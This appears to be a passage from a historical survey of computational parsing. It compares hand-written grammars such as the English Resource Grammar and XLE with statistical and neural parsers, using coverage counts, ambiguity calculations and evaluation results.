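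Taylor and colleagues sorted 10,014 noun phrases into 707 patterns and tested the grammar of the Alvey Natural Language Tools, a British research project, on one example of each. The grammar allowed the correct analysis for 622 examples, whose patterns accounted for 96.9 per cent of the noun phrases. The analyses used 54 rules, or 36 after merging those that differed only for technical reasons.

The result makes the grammar look a little better than it was. Taylor and colleagues added eight of the rules after seeing the data, including ones for names like "Mr. Joe Bloggs" and compounds like "water meter". They ignored the internal structure of any clause or prepositional phrase after the noun. They also applied the rules by hand, because the parser produced so many analyses that finding the right one in its output took longer. So the test showed that the rules permitted the right analysis,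 but not that a program would have picked it.

The 312 failures were mostly ordinary English. Phrases like "those who perpetuate it" caused 122 of them, and 24 were dates. Taylor and colleagues considered most of the failures oversights that a grammarian could repair. *Learning Unification-Based Natural Language Grammars* reports that a large English grammar distributed with a program called the Grammar Development Environment failed on an equally ordinary phrase, "all abbeys and an abbot".

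But a failure rate of 3 per cent per noun phrase adds up over a sentence. The sample had one noun phrase for every 3.8 words, so a 20-word sentence has about five. If failures are independent, the grammar would fail on at least one noun phrase in about 15 per cent of such sentences (1 − 0.9688⁵ ≈ 0.15). The verbs and clauses could cause further failures.

### Flat trees and real rarities

Flat trees also inflated the rule count for the Penn Treebank. Its annotators added brackets where they were confident and often left them out elsewhere. A phrase like "the dog and the cat" can then produce the rule NP → Det Noun Conj Det Noun, although NP → NP Conj NP and NP → Det Noun already cover it. Krotov and colleagues wrote a program that deleted each rule whose right-hand side it could parse using the other rules. This reduced 17,529 rules to 1,667.

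They then repeated the exercise, adding the treebank a tenth at a time. The compacted grammar was larger halfway through than at the end, because later rules made earlier ones redundant. Its size seemed to approach a limit, so most of the apparently endless growth came from how people had drawn the trees.

Sampson was not persuaded. In *Grammar Without Grammaticality* (2007), he repeated the count on 34,914 noun phrases from a more carefully annotated treebank of American English, with 131,302 words. This time 2,904 patterns occurred once, and they made up 8.3 per cent of all the noun phrases. The frequencies closely followed a formula:

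share of noun phrases = 3.1 × x^(−0.3)

The share is the fraction of noun phrases whose pattern occurs at most once in x words. When x is one million, the share is 0.05, or one noun phrase in 20. When x is one billion, it would be one in 160. These figures are extrapolated well beyond the treebank, but they show how slowly the share would fall as x grows.

Sampson predicted that any reasonable way of drawing the trees would give a similar curve. He also asked how a grammarian can tell a rare construction from a mistake, since both are rare. One of his examples is "the Thank-Heaven-We're-not-Involved viewpoint, It Doesn't Affect Us!", in which half of a quotation comes before the noun "viewpoint" and half after it. Few grammarians would have thought to allow this, but a native speaker wrote it and readers understand it.

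In *Grammar is to meaning as the law is to good behaviour*, Kilgarriff finds most of Sampson's case strong but notes that some rules, such as the one that puts "the" before its noun, seem to have no exceptions. In *Real bad grammar*, Foster agrees with Sampson that linguists shouldn't use invented sentences as evidence, but keeps the distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

Counts from the English Resource Grammar show that, for someone building a parser, Taylor and colleagues were right about most of English and Sampson was right about the rest. In *Implementing a theory at scale*, Flickinger (2024) counts how often the grammar's 300 constructions occur in 114,000 analysed sentences, or about 1.5 million words. The rule that joins a word to its complement, such as a verb to its object, applied 557,081 times. The rule for years in dates like "January eleventh, two thousand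 three" applied twice, and 30 constructions occurred fewer than ten times each. Someone had to write each of those 30, and together they helped with at most 270 sentences.

### What a large grammar couldn't parse

To measure how often a parser fails, a team has to run the grammar on text that its writers didn't have in mind, because rule counts don't measure failures. Baldwin, Bender and colleagues did this in *Road-testing the English Resource Grammar over the British National Corpus* (2004), using 20,000 random sentences and fragments from the written part of the corpus, a large collection of British English. The grammar's developers had worked mainly on conversations about appointments and emails about online shopping. The 2003 version of the grammar had 77 phrase-structure rules and about 10,500 dictionary entries.

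| Result | Share of the row above | Share of all 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The grammar had every word | 32% | 32% |
| It produced at least one analysis | 57% | 18% |
| At least one analysis was correct | 83% | 15% |

The 57 per cent usually quoted excludes every sentence with an unknown word. The 83 per cent refers to sentences for which an annotator found a correct analysis among those the grammar produced, an average of 64 for strings of 10 to 20 words. A program would still have had to choose the correct analysis from among them.

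*Beauty and the Beast* (Baldwin, Beavers and colleagues, 2005) describes how an annotator diagnosed the failures by simplifying each sentence step by step until the grammar could parse it. One sentence began "Always exercise gently to begin with" and told readers to build up slowly, since there was never any need to strain themselves. The grammar rejected "Always exercise gently" but accepted "Always walk gently", so it lacked "exercise" as a verb without an object. It also lacked "to begin with" as a fixed expression, "build up" without an object, and one use of "never". Every word was in the dictionary, but the grammar could not have parsed the sentence until someone added all four missing entries.

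The annotator, an undergraduate who was new to the grammar, got through about 100 examples a day. The 1,190 diagnosed failures had these causes:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing dictionary entry | 41% | "attack" as a noun |
| Missing construction | 39% | "a hell of a nice guy" |
| Ungrammatical text | 6% | "issues they fell should be important" |
| Fragment | 4% | "Once a Catholic, always a Catholic" |
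| Error before parsing | 4% | the program took "Whilst" for a name |
| Parser ran out of room | 4% | long sentences with many possible attachments |
| Layout | 2% | the "(a)" of a numbered list, read as an article |

These are shares of causes rather than sentences, because one sentence could have several missing entries or constructions. About 80 per cent of the causes were things a grammarian could add. Missing constructions needed much more work than missing entries, because a new analysis has to fit in with all the existing ones, and the gain was small. Baldwin and colleagues put it at no more than 12 per cent of the whole sample, but their own percentages give about 5 per cent (0.39 × 0.43 × 0.32). New dictionary entries could also help with the 68 per cent of strings that contained an unknown word.

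The developers did add both. By 2024 the grammar had about four times as many constructions and four times as many entries as in 2003. It produced an analysis for 95.9 per cent of 1,993 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Flickinger also ran it on the examples in the *Cambridge Grammar of the English Language*, an 1,800-page reference book, and it parsed 94.7 per cent of the grammatical ones. That looks like the same result, but the book's examples are much shorter. At equal lengths the two sets differ a good deal:

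| Length in words | *Wall Street Journal* | *Cambridge Grammar* examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6–10 | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| 11–15 | 97.1% | 90.6% |
| 16–20 | 97.8% | 88.5% |
| 21–25 | 96.7% | 82.9% |
| 26–30 | 96.3% | 76.5% |

The book's examples illustrate every construction its authors knew of, whereas journalists mostly use common ones. The grammar still couldn't parse "The harder the task, the more she relished it" or "Nobody move", though any English speaker would accept both.

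The grammar has improved since 2003, but it is hard to measure exactly how much. Its developers had already analysed tens of thousands of *Wall Street Journal* sentences, so this text was familiar to them, whereas the British corpus had been new. Flickinger's figures also count a sentence as parsed even if all its analyses are wrong. Still, thirty years of work had filled most of the gaps in the grammar's coverage of edited news text, which does not fit the idea that new gaps appear as fast as people can add rules.

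### One more phrase, three times the readings

The number of analyses per sentence grew as gaps in the grammars' coverage closed. Most of the growth comes from phrases like "with the telescope", and one can calculate its rate exactly.

"Bill saw the man" has two places where a prepositional phrase can attach, "saw" and "man". If "with the telescope" attaches to "saw", the next phrase can no longer attach to "man", because the branches of the tree would cross. But the next phrase can attach to "telescope", so there are again two open places. If "with the telescope" attaches to "man", the next phrase can go with "saw", "man" or "telescope". That makes 2 + 3 = 5 readings of "Bill saw the man with the telescope in the park":

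| "with the telescope" attaches to | "in the park" attaches to | Meaning | Places open to a third phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| saw | saw | Bill used the telescope, and the sighting was in the park | 2 |
| saw | telescope | Bill used the telescope that was in the park | 3 |
| man | saw | The man had the telescope, and the sighting was in the park | 2 |
| man | man | The man with the telescope was the one in the park | 3 |
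| man | telescope | The man had the telescope that was in the park | 4 |

The last column adds up to 14, the number of readings with three phrases. Doing the same for each of those 14 gives 42 readings with four phrases.

Church and Patil (1982), in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity*, recognised these as Catalan numbers, a well-known series in mathematics. The m-th Catalan number is the number of ways to arrange m pairs of brackets so that they nest properly:

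Cat(m) = C(2m, m) − C(2m, m − 1)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The first term counts every way of ordering m opening and m closing brackets, and the second removes the orders in which a bracket closes before it opens. A verb with an object and n phrases has Cat(n + 1) readings, so four phrases give 252 − 210 = 42 readings and nine give 16,796. Each extra phrase multiplies the number of readings by a larger factor than the last, and the factor approaches four.

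Church and Patil checked the theory on a parser at MIT, using sentences like "It was the number of products of products of products." The prepositional phrases in these sentences can attach only to nouns, so there are fewer readings than when phrases can also attach to a verb. The parser found exactly the predicted Catalan number of trees each time, up to 4,862 for nine phrases.

Other ambiguities combine with these. If a word can be a noun or a verb, the parser has to add the readings for each. Church and Patil give the example of a sentence containing "to total with products near profits", which has five readings if "total" is a noun and two if it is a verb, so seven in all. If the subject and the predicate are independently ambiguous, their numbers of readings multiply.

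### The price of coverage

Catalan numbers also show how many readings a single useful rule can add. Rule 6 of the seven-rule grammar attaches a prepositional phrase to a verb phrase. A sentence like Bill's with four such phrases has 42 readings with the rule and would have 14 without it, and the correct reading is already among the 14. The grammar needs rule 6 for the correct reading of "Bill saw the man on Tuesday", but the rule applies just as readily to every other prepositional phrase after a verb.

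Adding dictionary entries also increases the number of competing analyses. The English Resource Grammar averaged about 64 analyses for British corpus strings of 10 to 20 words. When its developers added the missing vocabulary for 300 items from tourism brochures, coverage rose above 90 per cent and the average was 187 analyses, although the strings averaged only 13 words. The texts were different, so vocabulary can't account for the whole difference, but Baldwin and colleagues think gaps in the dictionary kept the number down for the British corpus.

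By 2018 the grammar had 21 readings for "My favorite town criers speak clearly", according to Bender and Emerson. In one of them, town criers clearly speak the speaker's favourite thing, perhaps a language. The grammar had 35,094 readings for the opening sentence of a *Guardian* article about a bone from a Siberian cave.

A grammarian can reduce the number of analyses by making rules stricter, and this grammar is already far stricter than most. Grammars taken from treebanks typically allow thousands or even millions of analyses per sentence. Stricter rules can also cause failures, however. In the British corpus, overly strict conditions, such as those on which phrases "and" can join, accounted for 16 per cent of the causes of failure. The University of Oslo describes the same trade-off among parsers in general, where parsers that accept unrestricted text give less detailed and less accurate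 output.

A parser can easily store all these analyses in a packed form, often called a parse forest, which lists each possible phrase once with the different ways of building it. In "Bill saw the man with the telescope", the forest has one verb phrase covering everything after "Bill", with two ways to build it. Any larger phrase refers to that single entry, so the parser never copies the two trees. If a subject has 5 readings and a predicate has 14, the forest stores the two sets separately rather than all 70 combinations.

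The saving is large for long sentences. "Bill saw the man" followed by nine three-word phrases has 31 words and 16,796 readings, but the table has to cover only 31 × 32 / 2 = 496 stretches of words. Church and Patil proposed going further, by having the parser count the phrases and look up the corresponding set of trees. Later steps with information about meaning could then rule out some of the trees. This lets a program postpone the choice until it has better evidence, but it still has to choose if it needs to translate the sentence or answer a question about it.

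### Moving rules into the dictionary

Some choices depend on facts about a particular word, which a grammarian can record. "Put" takes an object and exactly one phrase saying where the object goes, so "Put the block in the box on the table" has only two readings. Either the block is already in the box and should go on the table, or the block should go in the box that is on the table. "Saw" would allow three more readings, but these are ruled out for "put" because they would give it either two places or none. With four prepositional phrases, "put" has 14 readings where "saw" has 42.

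Lexicalised grammars store most of their information in the entries for individual words. The entry for "put" lists the phrases the verb requires, and one general rule combines any verb with the phrases in its entry. The grammarian doesn't have to write a separate phrase-structure rule for each kind of verb, and can correct one verb's entry without changing the others. Such a grammar also rejects "Bill put the block", which a rule for all verbs with objects would accept.

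A parser can also use these entries to save time, through supertagging. Before parsing begins, a trained program uses the neighbouring words to predict which hand-written entry each word needs. Choosing the entry for "saw" that takes an object rules out every tree in which "saw" is a tool. Bender and Emerson report that an extended version by Rebecca Dridan, which also recognises fixed expressions, made parsing four times as fast and slightly more accurate.

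The disadvantage is that the grammar now has to grow with the vocabulary. New text keeps adding new words, much as the Penn Treebank kept adding new rules, and it may also use words already in the dictionary in new ways. These new uses accounted for 32 per cent of all causes of failure in the British corpus, and missing fixed expressions for another 8 per cent.

Nouns are easier to add than verbs. In 2003 the ten most common noun types covered 96 per cent of noun entries, so a grammarian could usually put a new noun into an existing type. The ten most common verb types covered 77 per cent of verb entries, as one might expect from Gross's tables. A word's use can also depend on conditions that are easy to miss. When "tell" means "find out", as in "Not sure how you can tell", it needs a word like "can" or "how". "Can you tell?" is fine, but "They might tell" has a different meaning. Baldwin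 and colleagues noticed this use in the corpus, but it contained too few examples to establish the conditions, so they had to work them out themselves.

By 2024 the grammar had 1,400 types of word, 242 of which never occurred in the 114,000 analysed sentences. All of this work has to be repeated for each language. In *The DELPH-IN Grammary*, Bond and Flickinger (2026) collect 23 grammars of this kind for 17 languages. They name five languages with mature, broad grammars: English, German, Japanese, Norwegian and Spanish.

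Entries that list what a word requires also can't represent what is merely likely. A grammarian could write a rule against seeing with a beard, but would then have to consider every other noun, and the rule would be wrong in a fantasy story where someone did see with one.

### Missing rules and missing preferences

A parser can give a wrong answer because it lacks a rule or because it chooses badly among the analyses its rules allow. The compaction experiment separates these two problems unusually well. Krotov and colleagues deleted a rule only if other rules could cover the same words, so the small grammar could still parse every sentence that the large one could. Its accuracy nevertheless collapsed:

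| Grammar | Rules | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 15,421 | 77.9% | 70.6% |
| Without rules that occurred once | 7,278 | 77.7% | 70.8% |
| Also without rules that probabilities show to be redundant | 6,417 | 77.2% | 70.8% |
| Without every rule that others can replace | 1,122 | 19.2% | 30.9% |

The program deleted rules such as VP → Verb NP PP, which the treebank uses when a prepositional phrase belongs to the verb. VP → Verb NP and NP → NP PP can cover the same words, but only by attaching the phrase to the noun. With just those two rules, a parser can still analyse "saw the man with the telescope", but only on the reading where the man has the telescope. Roughly 5,000 of the rules in the treebank grammar added nothing to coverage but greatly improved accuracy, because they and their probabilities recorded which structures people use. Johnson reaches a similar conclusion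 by another method in *The effect of alternative tree representations on tree bank grammars*, finding that only about 9 per cent of the treebank's rules could be removed without changing which tree the parser ranks highest.

The British corpus results can be divided in the same way. Of the strings whose words were all in the dictionary, 43 per cent got no analysis and another 10 per cent got only wrong ones. Apart from errors in the text and a few technical failures, these cases required more rules or dictionary entries. The other 47 per cent got a correct analysis, usually along with dozens of others, and the parser needed a way to choose it. Two decades later, about 96 per cent of newspaper sentences got an analysis. If nine in ten of those sentences got a correct one, as Baldwin and colleagues found for the kinds of text the grammar was built for, choosing the correct analysis had become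 the main problem for about 86 per cent of sentences.

Hand-written grammars do fail on some sentences because rules are missing, but on ordinary edited text these failures became less common as people worked on the grammars. The remaining gaps involve rare constructions and new uses of words, and closing each one helps with fewer sentences than the last. The lack of preferences between readings can become a bigger problem as coverage grows, because every rule or entry that raises coverage can also add readings to sentences the grammar already handled. Roux's parser discarded analyses as it went along, so a missing rule and a bad choice between analyses would both have appeared as a wrong or missing relation in the output. The obvious remedy for either was to write another rule, and some of the 60,000 rules in the Xerox grammar were probably preferences written as requirements.

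## Contests between hand-written grammars and trained systems

If hand-written grammars mainly lacked a way to choose between readings, they should do well on tasks where few readings are possible, and badly on full parsing unless a trained program makes the choice. Researchers have tested hand-written rules and trained systems on the same text since the mid-1990s. They began with tagging, which means giving each word its class, such as noun or verb, and in those early tests the hand-written rules easily outperformed the trained systems.

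### Tagging French and English

In 1995 Chanod and Tapanainen, at the Xerox laboratory in Grenoble, built two taggers for French and spent about a month on each. According to *Tagging French*, both taggers used the same dictionary of each word's possible classes, so they differed only in how they chose a class.

The statistical tagger learned from untagged text which classes tend to follow which. At first it got 13 per cent of words wrong, and Chanod and Tapanainen spent the month adjusting its starting values by hand. It had trouble with "Le train part à cinq heures" (The train leaves at five), because "part" can also be a noun. Two new settings corrected this sentence but raised the overall error rate by more than half.

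For the other tagger, they first identified the words that caused the most ambiguity. In a million words of newspaper text, just 16 word forms, such as "de", "la" and "est", accounted for half of the ambiguity, so a few rules could resolve much of it. They wrote 75 rules, using only 50 sentences as a guide. Of the 75, 39 covered nearly certain cases, 25 described tendencies, and 11 were guesses for when nothing else applied.

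| Test text | Words | Errors with rules | Errors with statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic reports | 5,752 | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| Newspaper text with typos and awkward names | 12,000 | 2.5% | 5.0% |

Some of the statistical tagger's mistakes look silly. In "Je ne le pense pas" (I don't think so) and "Il ne le pense pas" (He doesn't think so), the subject pronoun shows whether "pense" is first or third person. A program that uses only the previous two words can't tell the sentences apart, because those words are "ne le" in both. A rule can use the pronoun, so here the rules used more context than the statistics did, the reverse of what happened in speech recognition.

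The statistical tagger had a serious handicap, though. Such taggers usually learn from text that people have already tagged, and Chanod and Tapanainen had none for French. They thought a month was too short to tag a corpus and train on it, so they spent the time setting numbers by hand, an approach that had also failed for Bender and the IBM speech experts. The result shows that writing 75 rules is a better use of a month than tuning numbers by hand, but it is weaker evidence about trained taggers in general.

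Samuelsson and Voutilainen removed this handicap in 1997. In *Comparing a Linguistic and a Stochastic Tagger*, they trained a statistical tagger on 357,000 hand-tagged words of English. Its accuracy had stopped improving by about 322,000 words, so more text of the same kind would hardly have helped. They compared it with the English Constraint Grammar, whose 3,600 rules remove parts of speech that a word can't have in its context. For example, a rule might remove the verb reading of "saw" directly after "the".

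The grammar leaves a word ambiguous when its rules can't determine the word's class. *Tagging the Teleman Corpus* attributes the grammar's low error rate partly to this and partly to its use of more kinds of information. Any tagger makes fewer errors if it can keep several classes for a word, so Samuelsson and Voutilainen let the statistical tagger do this too. They then compared the taggers on 55,000 new words, at points where both kept the same average number of classes per word.

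| Classes kept per word | Grammar lost the right class | Statistical tagger lost it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.026 | 0.43% | 3.72% |
| 1.048 | 0.15% | 3.20% |
| 1.070 | 0.10% | 2.80% |

These differences become large over a whole sentence. If errors were independent, the grammar would keep the right class for every word in about 92 per cent of 20-word sentences at the first setting (0.9957²⁰), and the statistical tagger would do so in about 47 per cent (0.9628²⁰).

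A better dictionary explains part of the grammar's lead. When the statistical tagger had to choose one class for every word, words missing from its training text accounted for 2 percentage points of its error rate. Even without those 2 points, it would have made about four times as many errors as the grammar at the first setting. The grammar's use of wider context probably explains much of the rest. In an earlier version, 844 of the 1,185 main rules used context beyond the neighbouring word, according to *A syntax-based part-of-speech analyser*.

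The two sides did not put in equal effort. Tapanainen and Voutilainen (1994) report in *Tagging accurately* that the Helsinki team developed the first version of the grammar from 1989 to 1993, using more than 100 million words of text in development and testing. Samuelsson and Voutilainen did not compare the work involved, and acknowledged that training might take less work to get 95 to 97 per cent of words right. Voutilainen was also the grammar's main author, but two linguists tagged the test text independently, without seeing either program's output, and ended up disagreeing about only 21 words.

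### The grammarian at IBM

Ezra Black, a grammarian in IBM's language group, wrote a grammar for parsing computer manuals. In the early 1990s, he, Jelinek and others ran an unusually well-controlled experiment on it, keeping the grammar the same and changing only how the parser ranked its analyses.

Manuals are full of attachment problems, as in "Print the file in the buffer" and "Print the file on the printer". Black, Jelinek and colleagues used about 25,000 sentences to develop the grammar, which had 672 rule templates, each standing for many specific rules. The test set was 760 new sentences of 7 to 17 words. As they report in *Towards History-based Grammars*, the correct analysis was among those the grammar allowed for 90 per cent of the sentences. How often the parser picked it depended on the ranking:

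| What the probabilities took into account | Correct analysis ranked first |
|---|---|
| One fixed probability for each rule | 60% |
| Mainly the main words of each phrase and of the phrase above it | 66% |
| Main words, rules and detailed categories, including those higher in the tree | 75% |

The program selected which facts to use by growing a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions chosen because their answers best predict which rule applies next. This halved the grammar's shortfall from 90 per cent without adding any rules. Black and colleagues proposed that the grammarian make sure the right analysis is available and that statistical methods be used to select it.

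They also tried models with even more context, which did slightly worse. They suspected that the training text, about 9,000 parsed sentences, was too small. Roux's team had a similar problem in 2016, when it gave its classifier too wide a window.

David Magerman, one of Black's co-authors, then built a parser, SPATTER, that did without the grammar. It built a tree through a series of small decisions, such as a word's class, whether the word began or ended a phrase, and what kind of phrase it was. Decision trees gave each choice a probability, and the parser looked for the tree whose probabilities had the highest product. In *Statistical Decision-Tree Models for Parsing*, Magerman reports training it on 30,800 sentences and testing it on 1,473 from the same kind of manual. SPATTER scored 76 per cent, and Black's grammar, after ten years of work, scored 69.

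The score is the share of sentences in which no phrase crosses a correct one. In "Bill saw the man with the telescope", the phrase "saw the man" crosses "the man with the telescope", because they overlap and neither contains the other. The measure is lenient, since a parser that proposes only a few phrases has few chances to cross anything. Magerman (1994), in *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition*, calls it misguided and says he used it only because the grammar's published results did. SPATTER's trees exactly matched the human ones for only 38 per cent of sentences, or 45 per cent if word classes are ignored.

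The version of the grammar that scored 69 per cent already used probabilities, though only one for each rule, so this was not quite a contest between rules and statistics. That version did not use the ranking that had raised the grammar's accuracy from 60 to 75 per cent on the other test. The contest therefore shows that a parser trained on many sentences with rich context could beat a grammar with crude preferences, but not that it could beat the same grammar with good ones.

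Magerman had hoped to show that statistics could replace linguistics altogether, but he concluded that he hadn't. SPATTER had no information about word endings, so what it learned about a singular noun often didn't carry over to the plural. He argued that linguists should stop writing "large and unwieldy rule bases" and instead suggest which facts to give a trained parser. He suspected that 10,000 times as much data would have made even these suggestions unnecessary, but nobody could annotate half a billion sentences. Language models later avoided this problem by learning from unannotated text.

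### Grammars with learned preferences

By 2004 several large hand-written grammars used trained programs to rank their analyses. In *Speed and Accuracy in Shallow and Deep Stochastic Parsing*, Kaplan, Riezler and colleagues compared one of these grammars, which ran on the Palo Alto Research Center's XLE system, with the Collins parser, which many research groups were using as a ready-made component. They tested both on recovering grammatical relations and features such as tense from 560 *Wall Street Journal* sentences.

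| Parser | Precision | Recall | Combined score | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins | 78.3 | 71.2 | 74.6 | 200 |
| Grammar, reduced version | 79.1 | 76.2 | 77.6 | 299 |
| Grammar, complete version | 79.4 | 79.8 | 79.6 | 985 |

Most of the grammar's lead is in recall. The relations that the Collins parser produced were correct almost as often as the grammar's, but the parser missed more relations, some of them because its trees don't represent them. For example, Kim is the one who will leave in "Kim promised Lee to leave", but Lee is in "Kim persuaded Lee to leave". A grammar can record this difference in its dictionary entries for the two verbs. In "He opposed the plan but expressed hope", the grammar also makes "he" the subject of both verbs, while a simple conversion of a Collins tree doesn't.

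Kaplan and colleagues had to write a program to convert the Collins trees into relations, and decide how much the conversion should help the Collins parser. They allowed for differences of convention but refused to add facts about particular verbs, since that would have given the Collins parser part of their grammar. The answer key also favoured the grammar a little, because annotators had made it by correcting the output of a grammar of the same kind. They evidently changed a good deal, since even the best available analysis from the grammar would have scored only about 85.

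The grammar returned some analysis for every sentence, but it fully analysed only 79 per cent of *Wall Street Journal* sentences within the time allowed. For the rest, it either pieced together fragments, much as XIP could return a partial analysis, or abandoned some possible analyses to save time.

Overall scores can hide large differences on particular constructions. *Parser Evaluation over Local and Non-Local Deep Dependencies in a Large Corpus* (Bender, Flickinger and colleagues, 2011) tested seven parsers on ten constructions, using 100 examples of each from Wikipedia. One construction appears in "Original copies are very hard to find", where "copies" is both the subject of "are" and the object of "find". Only two of the parsers, XLE and Enju, represented the second relation. Enju combines a small hand-written grammar with a dictionary learned from the Penn Treebank.

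XLE was also the only parser to identify more than half of the cases where "it" refers to nothing, as in "it is suggested that...". But no parser found more than a third of the harder relations in phrases like "before and independently of all else", where "all else" belongs to both "before" and "of". Every parser, including XLE, missed at least nine-tenths of the examples of at least one type of relation.

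Another of the seven, RASP, also had a hand-written grammar, but its rules referred to word classes rather than individual words. It did worse than the rest on some of the easier constructions. So a hand-written grammar was not enough to give RASP an advantage on these sentences, and XLE's detailed information about words is the more likely explanation for its results.

Bender and colleagues left the English Resource Grammar out of the test because they had used it to find the examples. Leaving it out was fair to the other parsers, but using it to find the examples created another bias, since a construction the grammar couldn't recognise had no chance of being chosen. The test also measured mostly recall, and the researchers say their method slightly miscounted XLE's results in both directions.

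### On unfamiliar text

In 2013, Ivanova, Oepen and colleagues compared the English Resource Grammar with two trained parsers in *On Different Approaches to Syntactic Analysis Into Bi-Lexical Dependencies*. One trained parser produces dependencies directly, and the other, the Berkeley parser, builds phrases first. All three systems learned from the same 33,783 *Wall Street Journal* sentences, but the grammar learned only which analyses to prefer, while the trained parsers learned everything from them. The researchers then tested the systems on four other kinds of text without retraining them. Each score is the percentage of words that a system linked to the right word with the right label.

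| Text | Direct dependency parser | Berkeley parser | Grammar with learned ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 86.8 | 86.7 | 91.6 |
| Essay about software | 77.7 | 78.1 | 90.0 |
| General American prose | 78.1 | 79.8 | 89.9 |
| Spoken dialogues | 75.3 | 74.4 | 90.2 |
| Wikipedia | 80.6 | 80.3 | 90.6 |

On text other than newspapers, the trained parsers lost between 6 and 12 points, while the grammar lost less than 2. If a verb is rare in the *Wall Street Journal* but common in conversation, a trained parser has little evidence about which phrases it takes, whereas the grammar already has an entry for it written by a linguist. The grammar's advantage was clearest on prepositions, especially those required by a particular word, as "for" is by "look" in "look for peace". Ivanova and colleagues cite a similar result for Dutch from a 2010 study by Barbara Plank and Gertjan van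 Noord.

The researchers also tested whether the grammar led only because every parser had to use its categories. It has about 1,000 word types, many of them too rare for a program to learn from 34,000 sentences. When the researchers switched to the Penn Treebank's 45 word classes and its way of splitting text into words, the direct dependency parser rose to 91.6 on newspaper text, against 92.4 for the grammar. Most of the grammar's lead on familiar text had come from the categories and the splitting. On Wikipedia, the grammar still led 91.6 to 84.6.

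The dialogues and the software essay had been used in developing the grammar, which gave it an advantage on them, but the Wikipedia text was new to all three parsers. More seriously, the newspaper test left out about 15 per cent of sentences because the grammar had no acceptable analysis for them or ran out of time or memory. If those sentences contained 15 per cent of the words and the grammar had returned nothing for them, its score of 92.4 would have fallen to about 79. Ivanova and colleagues suggest using a trained parser whenever the grammar fails. On the same assumption about word counts, the combined system would have led by 0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.7 points on newspaper text.

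Speed was no longer much of a disadvantage for the grammar. Its most accurate version took ten times as long as the Berkeley parser, but a trained program that discarded unlikely dictionary entries before parsing made it nearly six times faster and lowered its score by about one point. This faster version ran at about the speed of the direct dependency parser, and all the scores in the table come from it.

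It is hard to avoid basing the answer key on one side's grammar when the other side's categories are less detailed. The organisers of the French EASy and PASSAGE campaigns tried to write a neutral key. PASSAGE had ten parsers, some trained and some with hand-written rules, and held contests in 2007 and 2009. *PASSAGE Syntactic Representation*, by Vilnat, Paroubek and colleagues, describes a format with six kinds of short phrase and 14 relations. Parsers must identify the subject of an infinitive when that subject appears in the sentence, so in "Pierre propose à Paul de venir" (Pierre suggests to Paul that he come), a parser should make Paul the subject of "venir". But the format leaves out finer distinctions such as tense and number. It made the contest fairer but gave less credit for the detail that large grammars specialise in. The organisers also planned to merge the parsers' output on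 100 million words, in effect by letting them vote, and to use the result to improve the parsers.

### Learning from the grammar's own output

Any program can train on a grammar's output once people have picked out the correct analyses. The neural parser that Bender and Emerson describe was trained this way and had slightly overtaken the English Resource Grammar by 2018, but the grammar was ahead again a year later. In the 2019 shared task of the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning, teams turned sentences into graphs of their meaning in five formats, two of them derived from the English Resource Grammar. Stephan Oepen and Dan Flickinger ran the grammar on the same sentences outside the official competition. *The ERG at MRP 2019* reports that it scored higher on both of those formats than all the purely trained parsers in the contest.

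The hand-written grammar again led on a test that favored it, since the correct answers were analyses that the grammar had produced and a person had approved. The answer key left out sentences the grammar couldn't parse, which a neural parser would at least have attempted. The 2020 contest kept one of the two formats and added material in other languages, and a hand-written grammar of English can't produce graphs for Czech or German. Teams from Hitachi and Charles University in Prague shared first place using neural parsers, which could learn all the formats in much the same way.

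Linguists had supplied the knowledge that these neural parsers learned, at least about which relations exist and how to label them. If a neural parser finds the hidden relation in "Original copies are very hard to find", that is partly because someone wrote an entry for "hard" and the grammar then marked the relation in many training sentences. A narrow win for the neural parser therefore shows that a program can find the right analyses without consulting the rules once the annotated sentences exist, but not that the grammar was a waste of effort. Every parser trained on the Penn Treebank also relies on linguists' knowledge, though less directly, because the treebank's annotators followed hundreds of pages of linguists' instructions.

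### Language models as parsers

Language models first improved parsing as a component of trained parsers. In *Constituency Parsing with a Self-Attentive Encoder* (2018), Nikita Kitaev and Dan Klein trained a neural parser on the Penn Treebank and got a combined score of 93.55. Using the same treebank but adding word representations from a language model already trained on plain text raised the score to 95.13, eliminating about a quarter of the errors. Later parsers of this kind reached about 96, compared with 73 for the plain grammar that Notre Dame's course extracted from the same treebank.

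Asking a language model to write out a parse is a different test, because the model may never have learned the required format. Ana Ezquerro, Carlos Gómez-Rodríguez and David Vilares tried this in *Better Benchmarking LLMs for Zero-Shot Dependency Parsing* (2025), comparing models that anyone can download with baselines that ignored the words, such as random trees in which no links cross. Most models did no better than the best of these baselines. Only the newest and largest Llama models beat the baselines for most languages, and even those models scored low.

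These results don't show that the models failed to understand the sentences, because dependency formats are full of conventions. In the most widely used format, "with" depends on "telescope" in "with the telescope", while many linguists would make "telescope" depend on "with". A model that interprets the sentence correctly but uses the other convention gets both words wrong. Much stronger models have also appeared since the study, so its scores don't show what language models can do in late 2026.

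Training on the format makes a large difference. In *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format Improve the Dependency Parsing Accuracy of LLMs* (2025), Hiroshi Matsuda, Chunpeng Ma and Masayuki Asahara had language models fill in a simple table, giving each word's class first, then the word it depends on and the label for that dependency. After training on treebanks, which are collections of sentences analysed by people, the models matched or beat the best earlier parsers across 17 languages. They still needed the treebanks, apparently as much to learn what the annotators wanted as to learn the language.

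### Depth, data and distance

Hand-written rules did best when the task called for detailed facts about words. On newspaper text, the English Resource Grammar led the direct dependency parser by about 5 points with the grammar's own categories, and by less than 1 point with coarser ones. XLE's lead over the Collins parser came mostly from relations that the Collins parser didn't output. Someone who only needed to know roughly how a sentence divides into phrases had much less reason to build a large grammar.

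More data helped a trained system only if its design could make use of it. The English tagger that looked back two words had nearly stopped improving after 322,000 words, since no amount of training would have let it use a pronoun three words back. IBM's richer parsing models, by contrast, used more context than they could learn to weigh from a few thousand sentences. These early results suggest that a wider context helps only when there are enough examples to learn from, which would limit Roux's claim that context is what matters. Annotated examples were always scarce.

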